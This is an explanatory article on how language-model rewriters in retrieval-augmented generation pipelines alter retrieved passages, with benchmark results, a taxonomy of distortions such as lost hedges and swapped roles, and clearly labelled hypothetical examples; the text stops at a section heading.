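# How Rewriting Retrieved Passages with a Language Model Can Change Their Meaning and Produce Wrong Answers

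## Retrieval-augmented generation and the rewriting step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives search results along with the question it has to answer. Without the search, the model has only its prior knowledge, which it learned in training and which can be out of date or wrong. The search supplies text such as encyclopedia articles or a company's manuals, which the operator can update without retraining the model. In many RAG systems, a second language model now summarises, shortens or rewords the documents to fit the question before the first model answers it. This often improves the answers, but the first model then works from rewritten text, which can misstate facts from the original documents.

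The method takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One model turned every chunk and every question into a vector (a list of numbers), and the search returned the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A second model then wrote an answer from the question and those chunks. Lewis and colleagues trained the two models together. Most later systems skip that training and paste the search results into the prompt of a general-purpose model.

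### One question from search to answer

A standard test set includes the question of who wrote the lyrics of "Can't Get You Out of My Head". The search returns several source passages, which are unaltered pieces of text from the collection, about the song and its singer, Kylie Minogue. In plain RAG, these passages go straight to the reader, the model that writes the final answer. In a system with a rewriter, the passages and the question go to the rewriter first, and the reader gets the question and the rewriter's output.

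*Align Documents to Questions* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewriters on this question. The compressor FaviComp wrote that "Kylie Minogue, Cathy Dennis, and Rob Davis wrote the song", and the reader wrongly answered Kylie Minogue. The paper's own system, QREAM, credited the lyrics to Dennis and Davis alone, and the reader answered Cathy Dennis, which the test set accepts. The reader did not have the source passages, which are needed to tell whether FaviComp repeated an error from them or introduced its own.

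Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance to Utility*, write the two pipelines in a compact notation. Plain RAG is

a ~ P(a | q, d)

Here q is the question, d is the set of source passages that the search returned, and a is the answer. P(a | q, d) is the probability that the reader gives to each possible answer when it has q and d in front of it, and the sign ~ means that the actual answer is a draw from those probabilities. With a rewriter there are two draws:

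d′ ~ P(d′ | q, d), then a ~ P(a | q, d′)

The new symbol d′ is the rewritten text. The first P belongs to the rewriter and the second to the reader, usually a different model. What matters most is that d has dropped out of the second expression. Over all the rewrites that might come out, the chance of a given answer is the sum

Σ P(a | q, d′) · P(d′ | q, d)

so the source passages can influence the answer only through d′. If the rewriter has turned a comedy into a drama, the reader can get back to "comedy" only from its own prior knowledge or by luck.

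A system can give the reader both the original passages and the rewrite. Kim and colleagues tried this on the benchmark HotpotQA, and 55.3% of answers matched the reference exactly with both texts, against 55.2% with the rewrite alone. They conclude that once a strong model has rewritten the passages, the originals add very little. That seems right on average, but we can't infer much from an average about the questions on which the rewrite is wrong, where the original would help most.

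### Why systems add a rewriter

The most obvious reason to shorten retrieved passages is to save money, since commercial models charge by the length of the input. *CompAct* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that running 500 HotpotQA questions with GPT-4o as the reader cost $10.75 with the raw documents and $0.28 with the compressed version, at practically the same answer quality. These figures leave out the computation used by the compressor itself. With that included, and with a smaller open model as the reader, the system needed slightly more computation than plain RAG on HotpotQA and about a fifth less on Natural Questions, where the compressor could often stop early.

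Irrelevant text also does harm. Search results are often long and only loosely on topic, and models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) examined cases where the supplied text did not contain the right answer. Given five full documents, their reader model (Flan-UL2, 20 billion parameters) still copied its answer from them 81% of the time. Given short summaries from their trained compressor, it did so 39% of the time, no doubt partly because a summary contains less text to copy.

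Some questions can't be answered from any single document. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a question about a conductor who is known for the "Virtual Choir" and has written for Conspirare, an ensemble based in Austin. One document may connect the conductor with the choir and another with the ensemble. A rewriter can combine the two facts in one short text, so the reader doesn't have to find and join them.

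Rewriting can improve a reader's answers by a large margin. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 72-billion-parameter rewriter with a 7-billion-parameter reader, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The reader's score (token F1, explained below) rose from 23.9 to 54.4 on HotpotQA and from 17.5 to 62.2 on a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they cover only questions where the rewritten text contained the reference answer. The supplied documents always included all the supporting paragraphs, so the rewriter was not making up for a failed search. But a rewriter ten times the reader's size does more than tidy the text. Across the study's set-ups, its text contained the reference answer about 80% of the time, and in those cases it had already done much of the answering for the reader.

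### Rewriting the query is a different step

The same literature also uses the term "query rewriting" for a different step, in which the model rewords the question before the search to find better documents. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) had a model turn each question into search-engine queries and passed the search results to the reader. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, use an example to explain why this can help. A user writes "my wife and I" where the financial regulation has "immediate family members", so a search on the user's words misses the rule. In their notation, the model turns the question q into a set of queries Q*, the search uses Q* to retrieve documents D, and the reader answers from q and D.

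Query rewriting can also lower accuracy. On questions from a Chinese securities exam, Wang and colleagues got 45.8% right with ordinary search and no rewriting, but between 38.1% and 44.4% with four existing query rewriters, all running on a 7-billion-parameter model. A bad query retrieves the wrong documents, but the reader still gets their original text. From here on, "rewriting" means rewriting the passages.

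### How much freedom the rewriter has

Methods for reworking passages differ mainly in how far they may depart from the source's wording. Reordering changes the least, since it moves the most useful documents to where the reader will use them best and leaves every sentence intact. Extractive selection keeps some sentences or words unchanged and drops the rest. It can't add invented material, but it may keep a sentence containing "he" and drop the one that identified him, so Xu and colleagues attach the Wikipedia page title to each sentence before selecting. Restructuring regroups material from several documents under new headings. How far it departs from the original wording depends on whether the system copies the material or rephrases it.

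Summarising is abstractive, meaning that the model writes new sentences, which can contain words and facts absent from the source. Question-oriented rewording, the approach of QREAM, can also add such material and changes the passages the most, because it rewrites them as a text that addresses the question.

More freedom to reword the source does not by itself produce better answers. *BIDER* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on Natural Questions. With the raw documents, which averaged 725 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), 35.6% of answers were exactly right. An off-the-shelf summariser lowered that to 32.6%, and a good sentence selector raised it to 38.0%. The paper's own system reached 40.3% with only 77 tokens. It generates its text, but it was trained to reproduce key sentences from the source.

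Three systems from 2023 and 2024 come up again and again in later work, mostly as the baselines that newer rewriters try to beat.

RECOMP, from Xu and colleagues, has an extractive and an abstractive version. The abstractive compressor is a small model, with 775 million parameters, trained on summaries written by GPT-3.5. For question answering, Xu and colleagues kept a summary as a training example only if it improved the performance of the model that answers the question. The compressor can also return nothing when the documents seem useless. On Natural Questions, it cut the input from 660 tokens to 36, and the share of exactly right answers fell from 39.4% to 37.0%. Without any documents, the share was 22.0%.

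CompAct summarizes up to thirty documents in rounds. In each round, it writes a new summary from the question, the next five documents and its previous summary, and it stops if it rates the new summary as sufficient to answer the question. Yoon and colleagues trained it on about 28,000 examples generated by GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reader, it shortened the documents by a factor of 47 and raised the share of exactly right answers from 29.4% to 35.5%. After the first round, CompAct is partly rewriting its own text, so a mistake in an early summary can carry over into all the later ones.

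Refiner (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a restructuring method that copies relevant text word for word, with enough context to make sense of it, and groups related facts in numbered sections. Five larger models produced the training examples, and a program checked their sentences against the original documents and kept those that a majority had picked. That check applies only to the training data, so Refiner, as a generative model, can still change the wording when in use. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reader, it raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 60.7% to 65.1%. With the newer Llama 3 reader, however, the unprocessed documents did better on all five test sets (70.4% against 67.2% on HotpotQA), which suggests that some of the benefit of rewriting is limited to weaker readers.

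### How researchers score the answers

Almost all of these results come from comparing the reader's answer with a reference answer. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference. Token F1 also counts partial overlap. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced an influential reading-comprehension test, defines both measures to ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and to use the best score when a question has several references.

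Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the reader answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. For F1, drop "the", which leaves four words in the answer, two of them in the reference. Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, is 2/4 = 0.5. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, is 2/2 = 1. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

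The Refiner paper measures accuracy only by whether the reference string occurs somewhere in the output. It does here, so accuracy is 1. Accuracy would also be 1 for "certainly not the monsoon trough", and Li and colleagues themselves note that the measure ignores the output's meaning. Other papers use "accuracy" for a second language model's assessment of whether the output is correct.

Five benchmarks supply most of the questions:

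- Natural Questions has questions that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA has trivia questions, most of which a single document can answer.
- HotpotQA has "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- 2WikiMultihopQA is a second multi-hop set, also from Wikipedia.
- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), asks about both famous and obscure subjects. Researchers often use only its 1,399 questions on rare ones, where prior knowledge is least likely to help.

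Scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. For HotpotQA, Yoon and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, and their Llama 3 reader got 29.4% exact match from raw documents. Kim and colleagues used the documents that come with the dataset, and a Llama 3.1 reader of the same size got 47.2%.

### Faithful and correct

These measures score only the answer, which can be right even when the rewritten text misrepresents its source. A text is faithful if the source passage supports it, whether or not the source is true. Xu and colleagues express this as entailment, meaning that if the documents are true, the summary must be true too. A text is correct if it is true in the world or, on a benchmark, if it matches the reference answer. Suppose a passage gives the wrong year for a treaty. A rewrite that repeats the year is faithful but incorrect. A rewrite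 that silently corrects it from prior knowledge is unfaithful but correct, and a benchmark will reward it.

Reader models can also draw on prior knowledge. On Natural Questions, the original system of Lewis and colleagues gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. Some of those documents may have contained useful clues, but where they didn't, the correct answers came from the model's prior knowledge.

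In the RECOMP paper, Xu and colleagues did not train their abstractive compressor for faithfulness, so they judged 30 of its summaries for each dataset by hand. On Natural Questions, every summary contained enough information to answer the question, but only 80% were fully faithful to the documents. On HotpotQA, 67% were fully faithful. One judgement in a sample of 30 changes the result by more than three points, so these percentages are only rough estimates.

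## What changes when a passage is rewritten

Percentages of unfaithful summaries, like those from the RECOMP hand check, can count very different mistakes together. A rewriter may name the wrong composer, drop the word "possibly" or leave out an exception, and a check that catches one of these can easily miss another.

The table below shows a source passage and its rewrite for each of seven kinds of change. Two examples come from *When Less is More* (2026), which studies models that compress a text and then reconstruct it. One is a real output from *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of condensing passages for a RAG reader. Another is a real output from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how rewriting alters the certainty of a claim.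 A fifth comes from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), which planted changes in passages to test whether other models would notice them. The other two are hypothetical.

| Change | Source | Rewrite | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced attribute | "The white strawberry was sliced for the tart." | "The red strawberry was sliced for the tart." | *When Less is More* |
| Swapped roles | "The doctor called the nurse after the patient fainted." | "The nurse called the doctor after the patient fainted." | *When Less is More* |
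| Merged people | Michael Tippett was a composer, sometimes ranked with Benjamin Britten. | Britten is known for Tippett's opera. | Zhao and colleagues |
| Lost qualifier | A lung disease is one possible explanation for what the X-ray shows. | The lung disease explains what the X-ray shows. | Belem and colleagues |
| Claim made more exact | "roughly 1.5 percent water" | "exactly 1.5 percent water" | Kaliutau |
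| Invented link | The theatre's director resigned in March. The theatre closed in June. | The theatre closed because its director had resigned. | Hypothetical |
| Misleading omission | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 50 but raised it in older patients. | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 50. | Hypothetical |

### Replaced, swapped and merged facts

The strawberry's change of colour is a case of knowledge overwriting, in which the model replaces a fact in the source with its prior knowledge (strawberries are usually red). The doctor and nurse example is a case of semantic drift, in which the rewrite stays fluent and on topic but changes who did what, or the scope or strength of a claim. *When Less is More* links both faults to larger models in its experiments, and distinguishes them from hallucination in the usual sense of adding unsupported content. In its example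 of hallucination, the source described a drug that reduced tumours in mice, and the model, when asked about tests in humans, made up a successful human trial in 2023.

Most errors in summaries seem to involve material that was already in the source. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, includes a manual analysis of 100 unsupported statements from model summaries. In 83 of them the model had mishandled the source text, and in 17 it had added an outside fact. One model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, accounted for 11 of those 17. These were ordinary summaries, and a model rewriting a passage to answer a question may behave differently. Still, a check that only flags names missing from the source will not catch a wrong name that appears somewhere in it.

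A model can easily confuse similar people or works when it rewrites a passage. *Dynamic Long Context Reasoning over Compressed Memory via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes about 17% of its system's errors to such confusion. The system mixed up brothers, films in the same series, or dates close together, and gave one the attributes of the other. This system compresses text into vectors, so the percentage doesn't apply to rewriters that produce sentences.

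Some changes of wording are harmless, but researchers differ on which ones. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, accepts synonyms, simplified motives and a smoother tone. It counts a summary as wrong if it turns a teacher into a father, changes "talking" to "arguing", or swaps two characters' actions. Those rules make sense for fiction, but a smoother tone can be a serious error in a medical report, where much of the meaning is in the hedges.

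### Claims that become more certain

Writers signal how sure they are with words such as "may", "suggests" and "roughly". In *Epistemic Erosion* (2026), Nnamdi and colleagues named the loss of this expressed uncertainty, which the paper's subtitle describes as an error class beyond hallucination. Kaliutau cites the paper as evidence that model summaries and rewrites can change how certain clinical, legal and scientific text sounds.

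Belem and colleagues measured a closely related effect in five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families. They took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, 400 of them chosen for containing a hedge or similar marker. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific ones as if for *The New York Times* and the medical ones in plain language for a patient.

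For a source x and a rewrite x′, the change in certainty is

δ = c(x′) − c(x)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite is more certain than the source. The main measure in the study, certainty distortion, is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero. Since there is no direct way to read c off a sentence, GPT-5.4 mini compared the two texts without knowing which was the original, and rated on a five-point scale which of them sounded more certain. It did this twice, with the order reversed, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions.

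Even when the models only paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 64.0% (the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3) of them. When they rewrote the findings in a newspaper style, the range was 44.3% to 75.3%. They changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often, in 24.3% to 38.3% of paraphrases and 12.5% to 26.8% of plain-language versions. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

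Repeated rewriting made the medical results worse. The small version of Claude 4.5 made 20% of the medical examples sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the shift happened in the first rewrite. The medical results are a reason for some concern about systems such as CompAct, which summarise their own summaries, although the study did not include one.

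The exact rates depend on a judgement that people find hard. When 129 people rated a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini matched the consensus somewhat better than the average person, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The overall shift towards greater certainty is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because random errors by the judge should fall in both directions. The study also used single sentences with no question attached, so we can't tell from it how often a RAG rewriter does the same.

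Kaliutau suggests checking whether a rewrite has strengthened a claim by looking for a situation that fits the source but not the rewrite. For example, a mineral with 1.49 percent water fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but not "exactly 1.5 percent". The same check catches "some streams" changed to "all streams" and "often" changed to "always", and a reader can do it without knowing anything about the actual mineral or streams.

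Strengthening a claim also fails the entailment test for faithfulness, because "the effect may persist" can be true when "the effect will persist" is false. Weakening a claim passes the test, because "will persist" implies "may persist", even though the rewrite loses information. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, therefore scores separately whether a diagnosis is kept at all, whether its wording has moved partway towards certainty, and whether the model has added hedging.

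### Invented links and omissions

Rewriters that combine facts from several documents have to connect them, and they can add connections that the documents don't make. In the theatre example, the resignation and the closure both come from the source, but the rewriter added the word "because". If the question was why the theatre closed, the answer depends entirely on that added word.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to treat causal links that the source doesn't state. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unsupported causal relationships among the errors of abstractive summaries. *InFi-Check* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, has a category for errors in the links between statements, including a reversed logical relationship. *LongNovel* is more lenient and accepts a cause in the summary if the events in the novel follow one another coherently.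 The stricter rule seems better for question answering, because people who ask a factual question often act on a causal claim in the answer, while readers of a novel's summary rarely do.

Omissions are harder to classify, because all summaries leave things out. In the blood-pressure example, whether the omission is misleading depends on the question. The rewrite is complete for a question about adults under 50, but if the question is "Does the drug lower blood pressure?", it could lead to an unqualified yes, which the source contradicts for older patients. Checking entailment one sentence at a time won't detect this problem, because the source supports everything the rewrite says.

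### Incomplete, irrelevant and inaccurate evidence

Rewriting can remove the answer from a passage. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to condense retrieved passages into short evidence, and tested it only on questions whose passages contained the reference answer. The answer was missing from 29% of the condensed texts on Natural Questions and from 39% on HotpotQA. These figures come from string matching, so they count replaced facts as well as omissions, and may also count answers that were only reworded. A version that reasoned about the passages before writing the evidence lost fewer answers.

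Zhao and colleagues describe case studies in which the condensed evidence is incomplete, irrelevant or inaccurate. They illustrate each failure with one question but don't count how often each occurs.

The incomplete case is a question about who starred in *Antichrist*, a horror film by Lars von Trier. The retrieved passage lists the film's awards, including "Best Actor (Willem Dafoe)". The condensed evidence kept the award but dropped Dafoe's name, which was the answer.

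In the irrelevant case, the question asks for the year of a successful South Korean comedy sequel with the actor Shin Hyun-joon. The condensed evidence describes a different show, *Sungkyunkwan Scandal*, from 2010. The authors prefer their own system's evidence, which calls *My Girl* (2005) a successful follow-up to Shin's original work. But the passage printed beside it says only "their follow-up" and doesn't mention Shin, so their system seems to have invented the link to him.

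In the inaccurate case, the question is which English composer, known for the opera *The Midsummer Marriage*, worked with Ross Pople. The retrieved passage is about Michael Tippett, the right answer, and mentions that people sometimes ranked him with his contemporary Benjamin Britten. The rewriter condensed this to "Ross Pople worked with Benjamin Britten" and described Britten as the composer of the opera, although the passage mentions him only for comparison. A reader that sees only the condensed text has no sign that anything is wrong, since the sentence answers the question directly and repeats most of its wording.

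The better version in the paper links Tippett with the opera and leaves Pople out. It is a less complete reply to the question, but the reader can still answer correctly from it.

### A comedy that becomes a drama

PopQA includes questions about film genres and book authors, but no published case seems to show a rewriter changing a genre to suit the question or naming a book's translator as its author. The examples here and under the next heading are therefore hypothetical, with invented names and titles.

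- Question: Which drama did Elsa Marr direct in 1962?
- Source passage: *The Borrowed Piano* is a 1962 comedy directed by Elsa Marr and set in a seaside hotel.
- Rewrite: Elsa Marr directed the 1962 drama *The Borrowed Piano*, set in a seaside hotel.
- Reader's answer: *The Borrowed Piano*.

The question assumes that Marr directed a drama in 1962. Given the source passage, the reader could have replied that her 1962 film was a comedy. The rewriter removed this mismatch by keeping the director, the year and the setting but taking the word "drama" from the question. In the opera case, the wrong name came from the passage, and the red strawberry came from prior knowledge.

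A benchmark could reward this error. If the person who wrote the question had misremembered the genre, the reference answer would be *The Borrowed Piano*, and the reader's answer would be marked correct. The harm would appear later, for example if the system kept the rewritten text and the user asked what genre the film was.

Real genre labels are often less clear-cut. If a rewriter shortened "comedy-drama" to "drama", the result would be partly right. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the missing "comedy" matters to the question.

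### A translator who becomes the author

The question here follows PopQA's usual wording for authors.

- Question: Who is the author of *The Ferryman's Ledger*?
- Source passage: *The Ferryman's Ledger* is a novel by Inês Valadar about a family of boat builders. It first appeared in Lisbon in 1931. Edwin Tarrow translated it into English in 1958, and the English version won the Aldgate Prize.
- Rewrite: *The Ferryman's Ledger* is a novel by Edwin Tarrow about a family of boat builders. It first appeared in Lisbon in 1931, and the English version of 1958 won the Aldgate Prize.
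- Reader's answer: Edwin Tarrow.

We can compare the original passage with its rewrite by splitting both into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one claim and can be checked separately.

| No. | Atomic fact | In the source | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Ferryman's Ledger* is a novel. | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Inês Valadar wrote it. | Yes | No |
| 3 | Edwin Tarrow wrote it. | No | Yes |
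| 4 | Edwin Tarrow translated it into English. | Yes | No |
| 5 | It is about a family of boat builders. | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | It first appeared in Lisbon. | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | It first appeared in 1931. | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | The English version dates from 1958. | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | The English version won the Aldgate Prize. | Yes | Yes |

The source supports six of the seven facts in the rewrite. The exception is fact 3, the only one the question asks about, which became false when the rewriter changed a name. That change also led the rewriter to drop facts 2 and 4, either of which would have given the reader a reason to doubt Tarrow's authorship.

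A rewrite can present an adapter as the author in the same way, but the right answer then depends on which work the question means. If Tarrow had adapted the novel into a play, he could fairly count as the play's author. If the rewrite doesn't distinguish the novel from the play, the reader can't tell which one Tarrow wrote.

### Wrong answers with other causes

Several other faults can put the wrong author in an answer. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a paper on language models that look up facts while they write, includes a question about who wrote *Rage*. The reference answer is Jonathan Kellerman, but the search returned Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with the same title. The fault is in the search, or arguably in the ambiguous question. A rewriter that passed on Woodward's name would be faithful to the search result.

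The source passage can also be false. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses test passages that researchers altered to support a wrong answer. One question is who wrote *How to Stop Worrying and Start Living*. The correct answer is Dale Carnegie, but the model gave the altered passage's answer, Herbert Croly, and added that the book's cover and online bookshops would confirm it.

A source may be false because it was itself rewritten. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, had models revise Wikipedia text before a RAG system used it. In one example, the revision dropped a key term and the system answered wrongly. A rewriter inside the pipeline does similar damage, but it leaves the original passage in the collection, where the two versions can be compared. If the article itself has been replaced, the retrieved text already contains the error, so checking against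 it won't reveal the change.

Finally, a model can misread accurate text. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about which of two companies changed its board of directors first. The model dated one change to December 2021 and the other to October 2021, but answered that the December change came first. It also got one of the dates wrong.

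An investigator needs the source passages, the rewrite and the answer to tell these causes apart. Comparing the passages with the rewrite reveals errors introduced in rewriting, and comparing the rewrite with the answer reveals errors introduced in answering. The investigator also has to check the passages against the question to detect a bad search, and against an independent reference to detect a false source. Many systems keep only the answer and perhaps links to the documents, which isn't enough to find out which step failed.

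### Published lists of RAG errors

The list by Leung and colleagues is among the most detailed, with 16 types of error. They built a pipeline to resemble those used in industry and grouped its errors under four steps: chunking (cutting documents into pieces), retrieval, reranking and generation. Their pipeline has no rewriting step, so the list doesn't cover a rewriter's errors. They note that other designs will produce other errors, and they deliberately leave out faults in the document collection. They also discuss an earlier list by Barnett and colleagues (2024), which has seven types tied to selected parts of a RAG system.

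Their list does include an error called "semantic drift", but there the term refers to a search that matches a question's keywords and misses its intent.

Leung and colleagues discuss rewriting in their paper only as a remedy. For answers that misuse the retrieved text, they suggest adding "refinement modules" that filter the context before the reader gets it. Such a module can remove distracting text, but if it generates new sentences, it can also make any of the changes described above.

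Someone who applied the 16 types to a system with a rewriter could easily blame the wrong component. In the *Ferryman's Ledger* example, the retrieved passage names Valadar, but the system's answer is Tarrow. This looks like the type called "misinterpretation", in which the reader misrepresents retrieved content. But the reader accurately repeated its input, which did not contain Valadar's name, so improving its prompt or replacing it with a stronger model would probably not help.

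## Why a rewriter changes facts

A rewriter can get a fact wrong even when given the right passage. Its prior knowledge may conflict with the passage, or the question may presuppose an answer that the passage doesn't give. The rewrite may be too short to include every detail, or the rewriter may overlook text in the middle of a long input. The evidence is strongest for prior knowledge, although most of those experiments used something other than a text rewriter. The other three explanations are plausible but have much less evidence.

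### Prior knowledge that conflicts with the source

If a passage and its rewrite both give Einstein's birthplace as Germany, the rewriter may have copied the fact or produced it from its training. But if the passage gives France and the rewrite gives Germany, the rewriter must have supplied Germany itself. *When Less is More* applies this idea to 1,954 counterfactual passages, which contradict well-known facts.

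In the study, a compressor turns 256 tokens of text into a few vectors, called memory tokens, and a decoder tries to reproduce the text word for word from those vectors alone. At 16-fold compression, there are 16 memory tokens. The researchers built compressors from five sizes of Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four sizes of Llama 3.2 (1 to 90 billion). They trained each one at 4-fold, 16-fold and 64-fold compression, which makes 27 set-ups. The main experiments all used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the decoder.

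The researchers tested for overwriting by asking about the altered fact after reconstruction and counting the answers that agreed with the passage. They tested for semantic drift by having another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 20 questions about each of 1,047 passages. The questions cover details such as who performed an action, what a pronoun refers to and what a qualifier applies to. In the paper's example, the dwarves are funny "except maybe Thorin" in the source, but in the reconstruction Thorin is funny and the dwarves are the exception. Five of the 20 questions have no answer in the passage, which helps catch invented details.

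The table gives the results at 16-fold compression. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original, and BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words in the two texts. The last two columns give accuracy on the two sets of questions.

| Compressor | BLEU | BERTScore | Overwriting test | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.986 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
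| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.988 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.86 | 0.988 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.84 | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 0.85 | 0.991 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.82 | 0.983 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.81 | 0.982 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 0.85 | 0.986 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 0.86 | 0.993 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A compressor's size makes little difference up to about 4 billion parameters. The largest compressors produce text that looks at least as close to the original but preserves fewer of its facts. Llama 90B scores higher than Llama 3B on BLEU (0.86 against 0.81) but does much worse on overwriting (0.65 against 0.82) and drift (0.60 against 0.83).

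These scores don't measure how often compressors get ordinary facts wrong, because the researchers chose facts that conflict with what models learned in training and dropped passages that all five Qwen compressors handled well. The comparison between model sizes is more informative, though the two largest Llama models differ in more than size. They were also built to process images, and the researchers removed that part before training. The Qwen models don't have this difference, and the largest one shows a similar drop.

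A weak decoder doesn't seem to explain the drop either. Even with a 32B decoder, the Qwen 32B compressor scored lower on every overwriting and drift test than a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder.

BERTScore barely detects any of this. At 4-fold and 16-fold compression, every compressor scores between 0.98 and 1.00. The scores fall to between 0.87 and 0.94 only at 64-fold compression, where much of the text is unrecognisable. At all three rates, the largest compressor in each family has the highest BERTScore.

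BERTScore can miss a changed fact because it matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. Suppose 255 of 256 tokens match perfectly and the last pair is "white" and "red", with a similarity of 0.8. The average is (255 + 0.8) / 256, or about 0.999. If a rewrite swaps the roles of a doctor and a nurse, every word still has a close match.

### Inside the memory tokens

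The researchers also looked for signs of these errors in the vectors themselves. Their first measure is effective rank, which describes how widely a set of vectors Z spreads over the available directions:

erank(Z) = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

Each singular value σᵢ is the strength of the vectors along one independent direction, and pᵢ is that direction's share of the total. The effective rank is 10 if the vectors spread evenly over ten directions, and close to 1 if they lie almost entirely along one.

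Effective rank rose with model size, from 857 for Qwen 0.6B to 1,169 for Qwen 32B. Once a compressor had learned the basics of its task, a higher rank was associated with more overwriting. *When Less is More* suggests that a higher rank keeps familiar alternatives, such as "Germany", close enough to compete with "France" in the passage.

An intervention gives this account some support. The researchers removed the weakest directions from the memory tokens of Qwen 8B. Light trimming closed about a third of the model's gap to Qwen 4B on one overwriting test and about a sixth on one drift test. Heavier trimming made both scores much worse, presumably because it also removed information about the source.

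The second measure, conditional entropy, is how undecided the decoder is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σ P(v | x₍<t₎, Z) log P(v | x₍<t₎, Z)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and x₍<t₎ is the correct text before position t. Entropy is low when the memory tokens clearly indicate "doctor" and higher when "doctor" and "nurse" both remain likely. The decoder's entropy was higher with the largest compressors than with mid-sized ones, and higher entropy was associated with more drift. The paper presents both measures as diagnostic probes, not as a complete causal explanation.

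These compressors produce numerical memory tokens, not readable text, so the result applies to text rewriters only by analogy. A text rewriter can look back at the passage before writing each word, whereas the decoder has only the memory tokens. The study also counts any change in wording as a loss, while an abstractive rewriter is supposed to paraphrase.

In an experiment closer to a RAG system, the researchers compressed passages 4-fold, had the decoder turn them back into text, and gave that text to a question-answering model. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, F1 was 33.3 with the original passages, 24.1 after the 0.6B compressor and 14.6 after the 32B one. These results are not enough reason to choose a small text rewriter, because the large gains in a small reader's scores in the experiments by Li, Hua and colleagues came from a 72-billion-parameter text rewriter.

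### Revision and the model's usual answer

When models revise, their output may also move towards what they usually produce. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. In one task, the models read 908 film reviews and guessed the reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10. Revision increased the mean squared error of all five models, by 5% to 29%. Human annotators given the same instructions reduced theirs by 18% on average.

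To look for a pull towards the model's prior, Tao and colleagues had each model explain its answers to a set of maths questions. For every question, they collected several fresh explanations from the same model, turned them into vectors and took the average as an estimate of what the model usually writes. They then compared the distances to that average before and after revision:

Δ = distance after revision − distance before revision

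A negative Δ means revision brought the explanation closer to the model's usual one. Δ was negative for all five models, from −0.113 for GPT-4o to −0.178 for DeepSeek-R1, and slightly positive for people, at +0.086.

This is only indirect evidence about rewriters, because the models revised answers and ratings, not passages. The distances also come from the maths questions, where revision hardly changed accuracy. The clear harm was on film ratings. Tao and colleagues call the pull one mechanism consistent with their data and don't rule out others. Part of the harm came from the prompt, in which the model had to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. With a more neutral prompt, in which the model was to make a change only if it found a specific error, the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

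The finding is probably most relevant to systems that ask a rewriter to polish its own draft. Unlike the first rewrite, which draws on the source passage, a second pass over the draft alone adds no new information.

### Evidence that a reader overrides

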